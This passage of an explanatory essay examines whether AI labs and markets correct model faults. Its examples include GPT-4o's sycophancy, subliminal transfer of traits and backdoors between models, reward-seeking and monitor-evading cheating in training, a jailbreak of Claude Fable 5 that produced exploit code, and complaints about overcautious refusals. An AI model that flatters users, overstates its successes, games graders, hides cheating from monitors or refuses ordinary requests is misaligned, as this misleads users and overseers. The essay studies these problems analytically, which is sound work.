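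OpenAI had reasons besides falling use to retire the model. Officials said in internal meetings that they had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima. A California judge had just combined 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and at least one killing, and the plaintiffs' lawyers said the suits had forced OpenAI to act. If the lawyers were right, legal pressure led OpenAI to correct an error that most customers had tolerated and some had loved.

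Business customers could use GPT-4o inside customized versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks after consumers lost it (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Software developers can use older versions of the model until 14 January 2027.

### Do people prefer a model that flatters them?

Experiments can separate a liking for flattery from a dislike of change, because participants have no old model to miss. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough so far, reports five studies with 3,075 people in the United States. The studies used instructions to make a single model behave in different ways. The sycophantic version affirmed whatever the user thought, while the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides.

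In one study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of these two versions. Those who got the sycophantic version rated it higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for making them feel valued (d = 0.73), where d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The groups' ratings of how much useful information they received did not differ significantly (d = 0.07).

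Another 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled versions and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The third version challenged users' reasoning. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of people, compared with the roughly 33% expected if they had no preference. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

People also seem to trust sycophantic models more. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher on average and had more confidence in the model's competence and integrity. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) extends the finding to everyday tasks, where participants gave an objective version of an AI lower ratings for respect and trust than the ordinary version.

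However, participants in the same study talked with the objective version about as much as with the most flattering one, even though they rated it lower. They averaged 3.57 exchanges per discussion with the objective version and 3.28 with the most flattering one. This suggests that a lab that looked only at ratings could overestimate the commercial risk of honesty.

It is harder to test whether people return to a flattering model. In the longest of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 1,364 people either had no AI or were asked to hold 12 conversations with one over three weeks. The sycophantic version made people feel more understood than the neutral one from the start, and the difference grew over time. By the end, people using the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. But participants were paid to come back, so the study cannot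 show who would have returned on their own. OpenAI did measure this in its own test of HH, and found that HH's users returned more often.

The three-week study also found that people with the sycophantic version were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Users whose friends start to seem a little less understanding are unlikely to blame a chatbot, let alone cancel a subscription because of it.

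### When ratings choose the next model

A small preference for flattery can have a large effect if developers use ratings to choose one update after another. Suppose that in each round they choose between two candidates. A improves accuracy by 3 points and leaves flattery unchanged, while B improves accuracy by 2 points and increases flattery by 2. If users' ratings rise by one point for each point of accuracy or flattery, A gains 3 and B gains 4, so the developers choose B.

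After five rounds, the model has gained 10 points of accuracy and 10 of flattery. Choosing A each time would have added 15 points of accuracy and no flattery. Yet every update passed its accuracy tests, and nobody decided to make the model flatter users. If users then protest and the developers restore the previous version, the model loses only 2 of its 10 points of flattery. OpenAI's return to its March version seems to have had a similar result.

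Users in this example reward accuracy, but real users often cannot judge it. Someone who asks whether to leave a job won't know for months whether the advice was good, though they know immediately whether it was pleasant. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on users' preferences showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, according to a later passage of Schechner and colleagues' article, which ziyunli quotes. Engineers kept using the preferences because the model was so popular, despite warnings from some staff.

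A rule that blocks any update that increases flattery would make the developers choose A. OpenAI's new launch rules could do this, as long as the tests detect small increases and managers enforce the rules when use is falling. Letting users choose a personality would probably work less well. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles does not reduce the preference for sycophancy, since most people in their study tried the alternatives and still chose sycophancy.

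### Business customers and fixed versions

Many businesses use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to it. They often want the model to stay exactly as it is. OpenAI therefore offers dated versions, such as the 20 November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which developers can keep using after newer ones appear.

One reason is that a company uses instructions to a model to specify how its product should behave, and a new model may interpret them differently. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business software, warns that a newer model may follow some instructions more strictly or apply safety rules more aggressively. A single request may also pass through five steps that each use a model to check safety, guess what the user wants, rewrite the question, answer it or format the answer. If an upgrade breaks 2% of the cases that each step used to handle, and the failures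 are independent, nearly 10% of requests (1 − 0.98⁵) go wrong in at least one step.

An upgrade can do this even when the new model is clearly better. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, moving from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the judgements that the older model had got right. Moving back would have lost 21.8% of those that the newer one got right. Together the two figures imply that Llama 3.1 made about 19% more correct judgements overall. If Llama 3 had got 600 out of 1,000 right, the results would look like this:

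| | Llama 3.1 right | Llama 3.1 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 right | 560 | 40 |
| Llama 3 wrong | 156 | 244 |

The upgrade to Llama 3.1 repairs 156 judgements and breaks 40. A company starting from scratch would do better with Llama 3.1. A company whose customers rely on the 600 correct judgements has to find the 40 that broke, and it may first learn of them from customer complaints. In another model family, moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 broke 22.6%.

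Companies cannot save much effort by checking only the cases where the new model seems unsure. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared several possible warning signs, including the new model's confidence, and found that none worked for every kind of task.

Companies also can't avoid upgrades forever, since labs retire old models to free resources for new ones. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of one business system, reports that forced model changes come roughly every 12 months and that checking each product by hand would be prohibitively expensive. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require less. But on 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice that the remaining GPT-4o versions would shut down on 14 January.

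Fixed versions of a model, which don't change after release, let a lab correct its newest model without breaking its customers' software, but they also keep old faults in use. The GPT-4o versions that developers can still use date from before the April 2025 update, so they lack its extra flattery. If OpenAI had sold that update as a fixed version, some companies would probably have built products on it and asked to keep it.

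### Do businesses punish errors faster?

Businesses have advantages in detecting errors. They can run the same test every night, and a programmer can see that code has failed without knowing how the model works. Businesses also spend enough to make a lab pay attention.

But many developers don't check closely. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that four in five open-source applications that moved away from a retired model did so only after it had stopped responding. The failures were often easy to miss. Developers who miss a complete shutdown are unlikely to notice a small increase in wrong answers, though companies with paying customers may be more attentive than open-source volunteers.

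The cost of retesting also discourages businesses from leaving. Suppose a fault costs a company $2,000 a month, and testing its software on a rival's model would cost $30,000. If its current model retires in a year, the fault will cost the company $24,000 by then, which is less than the cost of testing, so it stays. Once the model retires, the company must pay to test any replacement, and testing a rival's model may cost little more than testing the same lab's next one. Businesses may therefore punish a persistent fault about once a year, when a retirement forces them to choose again.

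Large shifts in business spending happen. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, while OpenAI's was about $40 billion, and that Anthropic's coding tool had become a developer favourite. Altman blamed mistakes in product direction and in the first stage of training. This shows that buyers will move to a more useful product, but it is not evidence that they left because of errors.

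Consumers were the quickest to punish a lab in these cases, making OpenAI abandon HH within a weekend. They push labs to fix faults that annoy them during a conversation, such as lectures, needless refusals and flattery so heavy that it becomes a joke. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it promised to reduce refusals and preachy answers. Consumers put much less pressure on labs to correct gentle flattery, and some will protest if a lab corrects it.

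Businesses reject models that give wrong answers in the tasks they test, and changes that break their software. A shop that uses a model for customer service may find one that starts refusing dubious requests as much of a nuisance as one that gets prices wrong. Businesses that sell companionship or advice have another reason to resist a correction, because their customers may prefer a model that flatters them.

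## Do errors pass from one model generation to the next?

User pressure can keep a fault in one model, but the fault lasts for years only if later models inherit it. If a lab built every new model from scratch, it could keep the same staff, rules and customers for a decade without keeping its models' errors. But building from scratch is expensive, so labs reuse much of what they already have.

### How a successor can acquire a fault

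Errors pass most directly through weights. Developers first train a base model, which can continue a piece of text but isn't yet much use as an assistant, and then train it further to answer questions and do tasks. Training the base is slow and expensive, so developers often use one base for several products. OpenAI, for instance, kept the base of its cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for later versions. Every model built on a base starts with its faults, though further training may weaken or strengthen them.

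Labs also reuse training data and scoring methods. If a lab still rewards users' approval, a model with entirely new weights can flatter users as the old one did, even though nothing passed between the two models. Retiring the old model doesn't correct the scoring method that led to the flattery.

A lab can also train a new model to imitate an existing model's outputs, a method called distillation. This is cheaper than paying people to write examples. Because a lab can train on a rival's answers, faults can also pass from one company to another.

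Two models can share a fault without one inheriting it from the other, since both may have learned it from the same web pages. To demonstrate inheritance, researchers have to put a trait into one model, control what passes from it to the next, and check whether the trait appears there.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues trained one model on another's output and discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the steps. In a typical version, a system prompt tells a "teacher" model to love cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without showing it the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats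 more often than it did before this training.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the number lists carry the trait only if the student and teacher share a base model. In the likely mechanism it describes, the teacher's prompt has much the same effect as adding a fixed set of numbers to the network's internal activity, and the student learns a similar addition by imitating the teacher's lists. A student with a different base model presumably represents cats differently, so imitating the lists would not push it towards cats.

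Traits may pass between models with different designs more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which natural-language text passed a trait between such models. That work suggests that Cloud's attempts to do this mostly failed partly because they used numbers. The paper also follows traits through repeated rounds of training along a lineage and, as its title indicates, describes a slow decay.

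The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied students trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Before training, one student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure rose to 50.4%, but only if the test used the same system prompt as the training. With no system prompt, it was 12.9%. Much smaller or larger additions weakened the effect, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

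This makes subliminal learning less worrying for labs that train all of a model's weights. However, Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains them.

Liking wolves is also very different from having a dangerous fault. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that most of these experiments can't show whether a student has acquired the teacher's preference or only a tendency to mention the animal. But it also cites experiments that transferred backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that favours emerald might produce a student that favours another shade of green. A lab looking for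 inherited faults could therefore easily test for the wrong trait.

### Family trees of two million models

Hugging Face records which earlier model a developer started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used data on 1.86 million models to draw family trees. One tree starts with an IBM language model and includes 146 descendants over five generations. Some other lines reach nearly 40 generations.

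Laufer and colleagues compared the information developers attach to their models, such as the licence, supported languages and intended task. Models from the same family resembled each other more than randomly chosen models did. But two models with the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent.

Random changes would produce the opposite result, making two children of the same parent less similar to each other than to the parent. Suppose a parent has 100 features and each child changes ten at random. Each child shares 90 features with the parent, but the children share only about 81 with each other. If both children change the same ten features in the same way, each still shares 90 with the parent, but they share all 100 with each other. So the study suggests that developers working separately tend to make the same changes.

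Licences changed in 15% of the parent–child pairs, usually from restrictive to permissive. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, forbids sexually explicit uses and requires developers to pass its terms on. Developers who replaced it most often chose licences without these rules, possibly in breach of the original terms. Descendants also supported fewer languages and shifted towards English.

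Documentation also became thinner. Many models come with a model card, a document that can describe the model's uses and risks. A derivative model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivative models had cards with phrases showing that software had written at least part of them. If a parent's card warns that the model gives unsafe medical advice, a derivative model could therefore inherit the fault while its card omits the warning.

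Fixes to a base model may not reach its descendants either. If IBM corrected its base model, the 146 existing descendants would keep what they inherited from the old version until someone rebuilt them.

The study can't show how often models inherit faults, because it compared descriptions of models and did not test their behaviour. It also covers only models that developers have shared publicly. A frontier lab that keeps its weights secret has better records of its models' lineages and more control over them, so its documentation might not decay in the same way.

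### Which traits spread during reinforcement learning

Inherited faults don't stay the same size, since each round of reinforcement learning can make them more or less common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that these changes follow the Price equation, which Harré used for firms and their routines. Here the population consists of all the answers a model might give, and an answer's growth is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before:

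change in average trait = covariance of growth and trait + average of (growth × change in the answer's own trait score)

The last term is zero for a trait that depends only on an answer's words, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it, so only the covariance remains. Suppose 40% of a model's answers flatter the user, and these answers also tend to be more thorough. If a reward for thoroughness makes the flattering answers 10% more likely on average, 44% of answers will flatter the user after one step. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, because flattery spreads even though it is not itself rewarded.

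Researchers tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer from another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, but they varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. When suggestions were usually right, following them usually earned the reward. The equation closely tracked how much wrong suggestions swayed the model as training went on.

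In a simpler simulation, traits became more common if they tended to accompany good answers and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones. A trait that appeared in no answer could not spread. So a base model that never shows a fault is safer than one that shows it occasionally, even if the lab trains both with the same rewards.

Training can also amplify a trait that has no effect on the reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers two ways of completing a task that earn the same reward. If a model slightly favours one at the start, training can strengthen that preference, because the more common behaviour is reinforced more often. For example, an automatic grader might check a model's code but ignore its summary of the work. A slight tendency to overstate successes in the summary could then grow, and engineers who looked only for a mistake in the reward would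 not find one.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, aims to help labs find the causes of such changes. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, developed a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. A lab that knew which pressure was responsible could change it instead of trying to suppress the trait afterwards.

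The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model aims for whatever its grader will score highly instead of trying to do the task. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to a similar hypothesis. A model trained on ten kinds of task can get plenty of practice at a separate method for each. With ten thousand kinds and the same amount of computing, it gets little practice at any one method, but guessing what the grader will score highly helps on every task. A lab that varies its training to make a model more capable might therefore encourage reward-seeking unintentionally.

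Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to make every model seek reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that their grader rewarded one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Versions with more reinforcement learning followed the grader more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. Nobody can yet say which differences between the two cases mattered.

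### Patching, retraining or starting again

A lab that finds an inherited fault can patch the finished model, retrain from an earlier point, or build a new base model. How long each repair lasts depends on how the fault was inherited.

Suppose a model scores 20 on a test of flattery. Half of that score passes to the next model through reused weights and outputs, and the lab's scoring method adds 10 points to every model. The next model will also score 0.5 × 20 + 10 = 20, as will every model after it. Suppose also that a patch hides 15 of the 20 points from users without changing what the next model inherits. The table compares the lab's options, using invented figures for the delays.

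| Repair | Weeks lost | Flattery users see in the next model | In the second | In the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch each finished model | 1 per model | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Retrain from an earlier point with new scoring | 6 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Build a new base but keep the old scoring | 20 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Build a new base and change the scoring | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A manager who has to release a model soon will choose the patch, because it takes the least time and works better than retraining in the next model. Retraining works better by the third model, but the lab would have to release six models before the patches had taken as many weeks as retraining. As in the capability trap, the extra work comes before the benefit.

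Uncertainty also favours the patch, which works for the moment whether the flattery comes from the base model or the scoring. Engineers may not know which is the cause, and if they guess wrong they could spend 20 weeks on a repair that doesn't last. Testing the next model would not show whether they had guessed right, because it scores 10 with either the new scoring or the new base.

Returning a model to an earlier point in training loses much less progress if staff notice a fault early. Anthropic's staff noticed one early in February 2026 and discarded only three days of training. If they had noticed it after several months, returning to the same point would also have erased everything useful the model had learned since.

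A late repair can make a fault harder to find. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) discusses labs that use an automatic monitor to detect and penalize cheating during training. This can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. If a model cheats on 20% of its tasks and the monitor catches three quarters of the cases, penalties might eliminate those and leave a model that still cheats on 5% of its tasks without being detected.

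Hu and colleagues propose a method that confines what a model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which developers remove after training. In their experiments, removing these parameters could also prevent cheating that the monitor had not detected. They tested the method only on small models with simple monitors. If it works on large models, a lasting repair could take little more time and effort than a patch, so time pressure would matter less.

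### Natural selection or domestication

Models vary, pass on traits and compete for users, so some researchers think natural selection will shape them. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition among companies and armed forces will produce AI agents that deceive others, gain power and take over human roles. This would happen even if nobody wanted such agents, as long as companies using them did better than companies using more considerate ones and later developers copied what succeeded.

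The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that the comparison with wild animals is misleading. Developers can plan ahead and choose which models to build on, so the process is more like breeding dogs than like competition among wolves. Developers may well choose docile and obedient models, and it isn't clear that even a ruthless market would favour selfish ones. In a shorter essay with the same title, Boudry (2025) says that the crucial question about a superintelligent machine is whether it evolved through natural selection. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

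Frontier labs still decide which models to train and release, so domestication describes their position better. But breeding also changes traits that breeders didn't select for. Soubki and colleagues quote Darwin's remark that a person who selects for one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". Breeders chose Dalmatians for their spots, for example, and also got dogs that are unusually prone to deafness.

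A lab can test for faults that its customers can't detect, such as a tendency to behave well only during tests, just as a breeder can test puppies for deafness even if buyers never ask about it. Boudry and Friederich's account implies that the spread of such faults depends on what developers look for and how much they will pay to remove it. Hendrycks's argument implies that such a fault will spread if it helps a model win users or contracts, because a developer who removes it loses business to one who doesn't. The two accounts differ less when developers haven't noticed a fault, since foresight is then little help.

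In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy in which profit-seeking firms use AI to automate production, including the production of more AI, but can't fully see inside the AI they use. Some machines distort production in favour of machines, at the expense of goods for people. They conclude that, without perfect transparency, these machines destabilize any efficient outcome, and that the only stable equilibrium under competition reduces consumption to "catastrophic levels" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

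A small distortion can take over. Suppose each ordinary machine leads to 1.2 machines in the next generation and each self-promoting one leads to 1.5. If 1% of machines are self-promoting at first, most will be after 21 generations. A firm that could see the distortion would stop buying self-promoting machines long before then.

Real labs know more than the firms in this model, since they can test a system and study its internal workings, but they can't see everything in it. The model also describes the eventual outcome of competition, and a lab might find better ways to inspect its systems before then. Even so, the model's implication for hidden errors is worse than Boudry and Friederich's, because good intentions don't help a firm that can't tell a sound machine from a distorted one.

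A lab is in a similar position when it uses its current model to write training data for the next. Its staff could read every list of numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves and find nothing about wolves. To detect the preference in the student model, they would have to test that model and know which traits to test for.

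## Does rivalry between states penalize stopping to correct?

Rebuilding a base model to remove an inherited fault could take months. Even if a lab could withstand the delay, its government might object that a rival country would use those months to get ahead and that its own country would never catch up.

Suppose two countries have equally capable AI, and its ability, by some measure, doubles every six months. If one country pauses for three months, it will have about 71% of its rival's ability from then on, unless it later progresses faster. If AI also speeds up AI research, so that each doubling takes less time than the last, the same pause leaves the country further and further behind. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, lists several things the leader might gain, including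 influence over technical standards, access to new markets and military advantage.

### How often states disappear

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a state that looks after itself less effectively than others will suffer for it, because no higher authority protects states from one another. States therefore copy what works for their rivals. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, other major powers imitated the Prussian general staff.

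Waltz's argument doesn't favour speed in itself. The Prussian staff studied past campaigns to plan the next one better, so its imitators were partly copying a way of learning from mistakes.

Waltz also noted that states disappear much less often than firms. He would have bet that a list of states including the Soviet Union was more likely than a list of firms including Ford to still exist in a century. The Soviet Union dissolved twelve years later and Ford is still in business, but Waltz was right that states in general disappear less often.

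Tanisha Fazal wrote in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) that a state disappeared about every three years between 1816 and 1945. The world then had about 65 states, roughly a third as many as now, so about 0.5% of them disappeared each year, compared with an annual failure rate of more than 20% among early American car makers.

If the rate had stayed the same after 1945, about 60 states would have disappeared by now, assuming an average of 150 states. Instead, conquest nearly stopped. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition drove it out within seven months. Other states that disappeared, such as East Germany and Czechoslovakia, merged or split peacefully.

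In *State Death* (2007), Fazal attributes much of this change to a norm against conquest. States between two rivals, such as Poland in 1939, were most at risk. Poland's location would have been dangerous however well the country corrected its mistakes.

A state can still lose a great deal without disappearing, just as a lab can lose customers without closing. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about how dangerous a race to AGI would be. James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let one country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or fully block a nuclear attack. So even a country with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true. A government might therefore refuse to pause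 because it wrongly thinks a short delay would be fatal.

Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race could be safer, because a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do makes miscalculation more likely. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument requires rivals to be open with each other, which seems unlikely if each is afraid of falling behind.

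### A halt in the race to the Moon

The space race shows that a country can stop flying astronauts for a long time and still win. In January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Pure oxygen filled their cabin, and they couldn't open the hatch in time. NASA flew no astronauts for the next 20 months. It published an account of what had gone wrong, redesigned the hatch, replaced flammable materials and stopped using pure oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad.

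The Soviet Union had met the same danger six years earlier, when a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber. It kept the death secret until 1986. In April 1967 it launched Vladimir Komarov in a new Soyuz spacecraft, although the uncrewed test flights had gone badly. The parachutes failed and Komarov died. The next crewed Soyuz flew 18 months later, so the Soviet Union lost nearly as much time by continuing as the United States did by stopping. American astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969.

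The United States had other advantages. It spent more on its lunar programme and started earlier, while rival Soviet designers competed for money. NASA also stopped only after people had died. And AI can speed up AI research in a way that rockets can't speed up rocket design, so a 20-month halt would probably set a country back much further in a race to AGI than in the race to the Moon.

### RAND's model of the race

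Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose careful or accelerated development. The country that builds AGI first receives *A* and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country also reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents catastrophes such as losing control of the AI.

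Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30%. The table gives a country's expected payoff for two values of *c*.

| Cost of acceleration to each country | Country's choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Careful | 60 | 34 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| 30 | Careful | 60 | 14 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 46 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 50 instead of 60. When the cost is 30, neither country gains by accelerating if it expects the other to be careful. Restraint is stable when:

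(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) < *c*

In this example, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the cost is above 16, both countries can safely be careful, but only if they trust each other. If either expects its rival to accelerate, it should accelerate too.

In this model, unlike in the earlier example of two labs, a country never gains by being careful alone. One reason is that both countries suffer the full harm from acceleration even if the careful one wins. If they suffered it only when an accelerating country won, a careful country would reduce the danger by winning. With the numbers above, being careful would then be better whatever the rival did, as long as the harm was above about 53.

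In a second version of the model, AGI may take many rounds to arrive, and the countries earn something from their existing AI in the meantime. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, *C* what a country earns per round if both are careful, and *F* what it earns by accelerating against a careful rival. If each country picks one course and keeps to it, restraint is stable when:

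*C* − *F* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*)

When the cost of acceleration is 10 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, careful development has to yield only 0.67 more per round than acceleration. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 6 more. So restraint becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer.

Error correction affects what countries earn while they wait. Careful development may earn more than acceleration if faulty AI loses customers and breaks government systems, but it will earn less if buyers mostly want the newest model.

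Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if their rival does. The threat can keep both careful if AGI is probably far away and both gain more from careful development. But it is useless if neither can tell what the other is doing, so Abraham and colleagues emphasize ways to verify promises.

They acknowledge that accelerating could cause small accidents and a public backlash that slow a country down. The Soyuz crash had a similar effect on the Soviet programme. In the model, such setbacks would raise *x* and make acceleration less tempting.

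### How much of a lead the United States has

The United States and China are not as evenly matched as the countries in RAND's model. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models that anyone can download are some months behind the best American ones. The gap in computing looks larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares two sites rather than two countries, but Epoch AI also found that Huawei makes far fewer chips than its American competitor Nvidia, so China would struggle to close the gap quickly.

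If the American lead were five months and every American lab paused for six weeks, the United States would still be about three and a half months ahead. A 26-week rebuild of a base model, like the one in the earlier example, would use up the whole lead. A pause like those of summer 2026 would therefore threaten the American lead less than a repair that required starting again.

The pauses of 2026 also set the country back less than the labs that paused, because other American companies kept working. When OpenAI stopped training in September, Google and Anthropic were free to continue. A national pause would set the country back more, though a shortage of chips would limit how fast Chinese labs could take advantage of it. Chinese labs that train on the outputs of American models might also slow down if there were no new American models to copy.

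### The suspension of Fable 5

Governments can select among labs more directly than markets do, because they can forbid a sale. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems.

On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude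 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models, which stayed on sale, and reports that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws and that all of them could write the same code.

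Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognize the Amazon technique. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster reports of ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

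The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users soon complained that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted more programming tasks.

Fable 5 had been offline for about 19 days, after three days on sale. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, which limited the damage. The forecasting company FutureSearch hardly changed its median forecast for when Anthropic would go public, but lowered the chance of this happening before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in late May to more than $65 billion by August. Nobody outside the company can say how much faster it would have grown without the suspension.

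The order probably affected Anthropic's competitors too. OpenAI had to preview its GPT-5.6 models for the government before releasing them more widely in July. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order, and that foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries. If those customers switched, a correction meant to protect the United States could help its rivals.

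### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon began over limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Anthropic's reasons for keeping its limits on Claude. Amodei had told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that using it for surveillance might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. These were partly warnings about a faulty product. But Anthropic also said that removing the limits would contradict its founding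 purpose, so better test results might not have ended the dispute.

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage, and ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend one designation while it considered the case. The court described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

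On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims about the other designation. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticizing it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

On 25 September the Washington court upheld the first designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

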